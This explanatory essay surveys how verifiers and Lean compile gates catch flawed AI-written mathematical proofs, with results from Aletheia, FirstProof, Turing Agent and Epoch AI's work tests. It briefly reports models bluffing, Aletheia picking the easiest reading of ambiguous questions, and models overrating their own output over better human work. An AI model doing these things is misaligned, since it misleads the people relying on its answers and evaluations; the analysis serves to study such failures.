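Google DeepMind has published more about its system's failures. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. A generator writes a solution, a verifier judges it and a reviser changes it, until the verifier approves a version or the system reaches a limit. All three work in ordinary mathematical prose.

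They made verification a separate step because the model found more flaws when it read a finished solution without the reasoning that had produced it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is.

Aletheia scored 93 percent on 30 olympiad-level problems without tools, higher than Deep Think with the same base model at every level of computation tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 percent, but more than 82 percent of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues consider this a good trade, because experts have little time to check proofs and may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

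The results on open problems were much worse. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The verifier let 212 answers through, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*:

| Mathematicians' judgement | Answers |
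|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

More than two-thirds of the graded answers were wrong, but the false acceptance rate is harder to work out because nobody graded Aletheia's attempts at the 488 problems for which it returned no answer. If every solution it withheld was wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong solutions, or 22 percent, and the rate was higher if some were right. As in GPT-4's Game of 24 tests, so few solutions were right that even at this rate, most of the accepted ones were wrong.

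The 50 misdirected answers are a different kind of failure, in which Aletheia misread the question. Some of the questions were misstated in the database or in Erdős's own papers, and others used terms with more than one accepted definition. Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. A verifier that checks the proof against the same misreading will pass it.

Even the 13 successes needed more investigation. Searching the literature for earlier solutions took longer than any other step and cut the team's count of new results from nine to five. A later revision lowered the count to four.

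Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think by itself on those 13 problems. It solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. This comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had already solved. The olympiad comparison is fairer, although the team couldn't precisely control how much computation Aletheia used.

A cleaner test came in February 2026 with FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent with different base models. Both returned nothing on the same four problems. Experts judged the rest as follows:

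| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The team reached its headline result of six solved problems by using its own expertise to choose the better answer to each one. Version A solved four and version B solved five. Three of the 12 answers were not acceptable, a much lower share than in December, although the problems were different and the models were newer.

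All 12 had also passed an extra check by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which labelled each proof correct, fixable or wrong. This check rejected one other proof, an attempt at Problem 3. It labelled version A's answers to Problems 5 and 7 fixable and revised them. Experts accepted the revised answer to Problem 5, but the revised answer to Problem 7 still relied on a divisibility claim that fails without further assumptions. Adding another evaluator of the same kind therefore caught some errors but not all.

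People also misjudge such proofs. According to OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026), the company initially thought its model's proof of Problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

### Measuring the evaluator

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) measures how many flawed proofs an evaluator catches, which these reports usually leave out. It uses 21 proofs, mostly from FirstProof, of which experts had found 10 flawed and 11 valid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking format.

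Sun's alternative makes the model write out every step in more detail and state where each assumption and theorem comes from. A proof passes only if the model can complete every step. To mark a step as flawed, the model has to identify a specific error and then check it again. This method rejected all ten flawed proofs but failed to verify three of the valid ones, a false rejection rate of 27 percent. One of the three relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, that the groups in question are linear. The model did not recognize this convention, so it did not accept the assumption.

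Ten flawed proofs are too few to establish a false acceptance rate of zero. A verifier that misses 20 percent of flawed proofs would catch all ten about 11 percent of the time. Sun also selected the proofs to be difficult to judge, so the rates may not apply to a system's ordinary output.

*QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that also separates its prover from its verifier. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This is a much better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems. However, the reported false positive rate of zero is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, and with only 17 accepted, the true share could plausibly be as high as 16 percent. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

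### Gates that compile a formal proof

A system can also write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean and have a proof checker judge them. For the theorem as stated in Lean, this practically eliminates false acceptance, which otherwise limits what a gated loop can achieve. The check doesn't guarantee that the Lean statement means the same as the original theorem. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum (Myers and Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers argued that formalisation could separate Aletheia's 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would help much less in deciding whether the results were interesting.

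In *Turing Agent*, published in November 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the gap between formal statements that compile and those that also preserve the theorem's meaning. Their system uses one agent to translate a theorem into Lean and others to construct its proof. The translating agent's statement must compile, and the agent then reviews whether it preserves the original assumptions and conclusion. If either check fails, the agent revises the statement and tries again.

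They tested the translations on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each statement was faithful to the original:

| | With GLM-5.3 | With DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled and faithful | 82 | 88 |
| Compiled but not faithful | 57 | 54 |
| Did not compile | 4 | 1 |

With DeepSeek, 54 of the 55 failed translations compiled, so a gate that only ran the compiler would have a false acceptance rate of 98 percent for this kind of error. Ishay and Lee's logic programs had a similar problem, since the solver detected syntax errors but not whether a program described the right puzzle. Turing Agent's own review of meaning must also have missed many of these errors, unless GPT-6.1 Sol was too strict. A formal system therefore still relies on a language model for some of its judgements.

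Turing Agent's advantage was also largest on translation, where its rate of faithful statements was 17 to 32 percentage points higher than that of Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same models. When Chen and colleagues supplied the Lean statements and asked only for proofs, Turing Agent finished 2.4 points ahead of Claude Code with GLM and 4.0 points behind with DeepSeek. Both systems had compiler feedback, so an elaborate loop seems to add little once a reliable checker is in place.

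For long proofs, Turing Agent also uses the compiler to avoid wasted work. When an agent splits a theorem into smaller claims, it must show in Lean that the claims together imply the theorem before other agents try to prove them. One proof used 108 verified intermediate results to show that the time at which a random logical formula becomes unsatisfiable has a variance at most proportional to the number of variables.

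One of their showcase problems shows how easily the verified theorem can differ from the original result. The original is about number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Turing Agent verified the corresponding theorem for characteristic zero, and an existing Lean library already contained most of the argument. Chen and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who saw only that the proof compiled would not know it.

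The problem doesn't arise when the Lean statement is fixed in advance. Cheng (2026), in *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices*, describes an entry to a November 2026 contest to shorten 60 existing Lean proofs and make them faster to check. The system replaces the current proof only if the new version keeps the exact statement, compiles on at least as many versions of Lean, contains no gaps and improves the measured score.

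Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof and normally issues a warning, but one of the libraries in the contest turns that warning off. Cheng's gate turns it back on because it could otherwise accept an incomplete proof.

The entry's score rose from 33.3 to 86.3 at an average cost of $2.77 per proof. More than 90 percent of the gain came from the first stage, which cost about $1.08 per proof. A reliable gate made the later rounds safe, but most of them added little. The next model's sessions added about 3 points, and a review by another model added less than 0.2.

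### Proofs from a single prompt

Some of the newest results didn't need a visible loop in which someone outside the model returns drafts with errors to fix. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

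The model may still have revised its proofs, since reasoning models check and rework their answers as they write. OpenAI has not disclosed how this model works or how much computation it used within each attempt. It may have learned to do internally what Huang and Yang's loop does with separate calls. The manuscripts are therefore evidence that a strong model can do without an outside corrector, but they don't show whether self-correction is useful.

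The figure of 4,000 gives a rough success rate, since the published manuscripts cover about 9 percent of the problems attempted. OpenAI had given no such number for an earlier selection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and Willison (2026) pointed out that readers could not tell how many other problems the company had paid to attempt without solving.

Checking the output remains a separate job. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). The Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code (November 2026). Coverage was higher in theoretical computer science, where Chen and colleagues found that 22 of 121 problems still lacked full verification, including the three they showcased. Here the formal checker runs after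 the model has finished, mainly to show readers which proofs they can trust.

### Work without a proof checker

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean, and the models' own judgement is still a weakness in such work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results by the standard expected of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

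Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next round included newer models, and that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference would be a serious fault in an evaluator, because a model that overrates its own draft will stop revising too early and, if it also controls the acceptance rule, may reject a better version written by someone else. Epoch AI did not test a gated loop, so its results can't show how much an independent evaluator would help. They do suggest that a model's success on proofs is a poor guide to how well it will judge its own work on tasks without written criteria for correctness.
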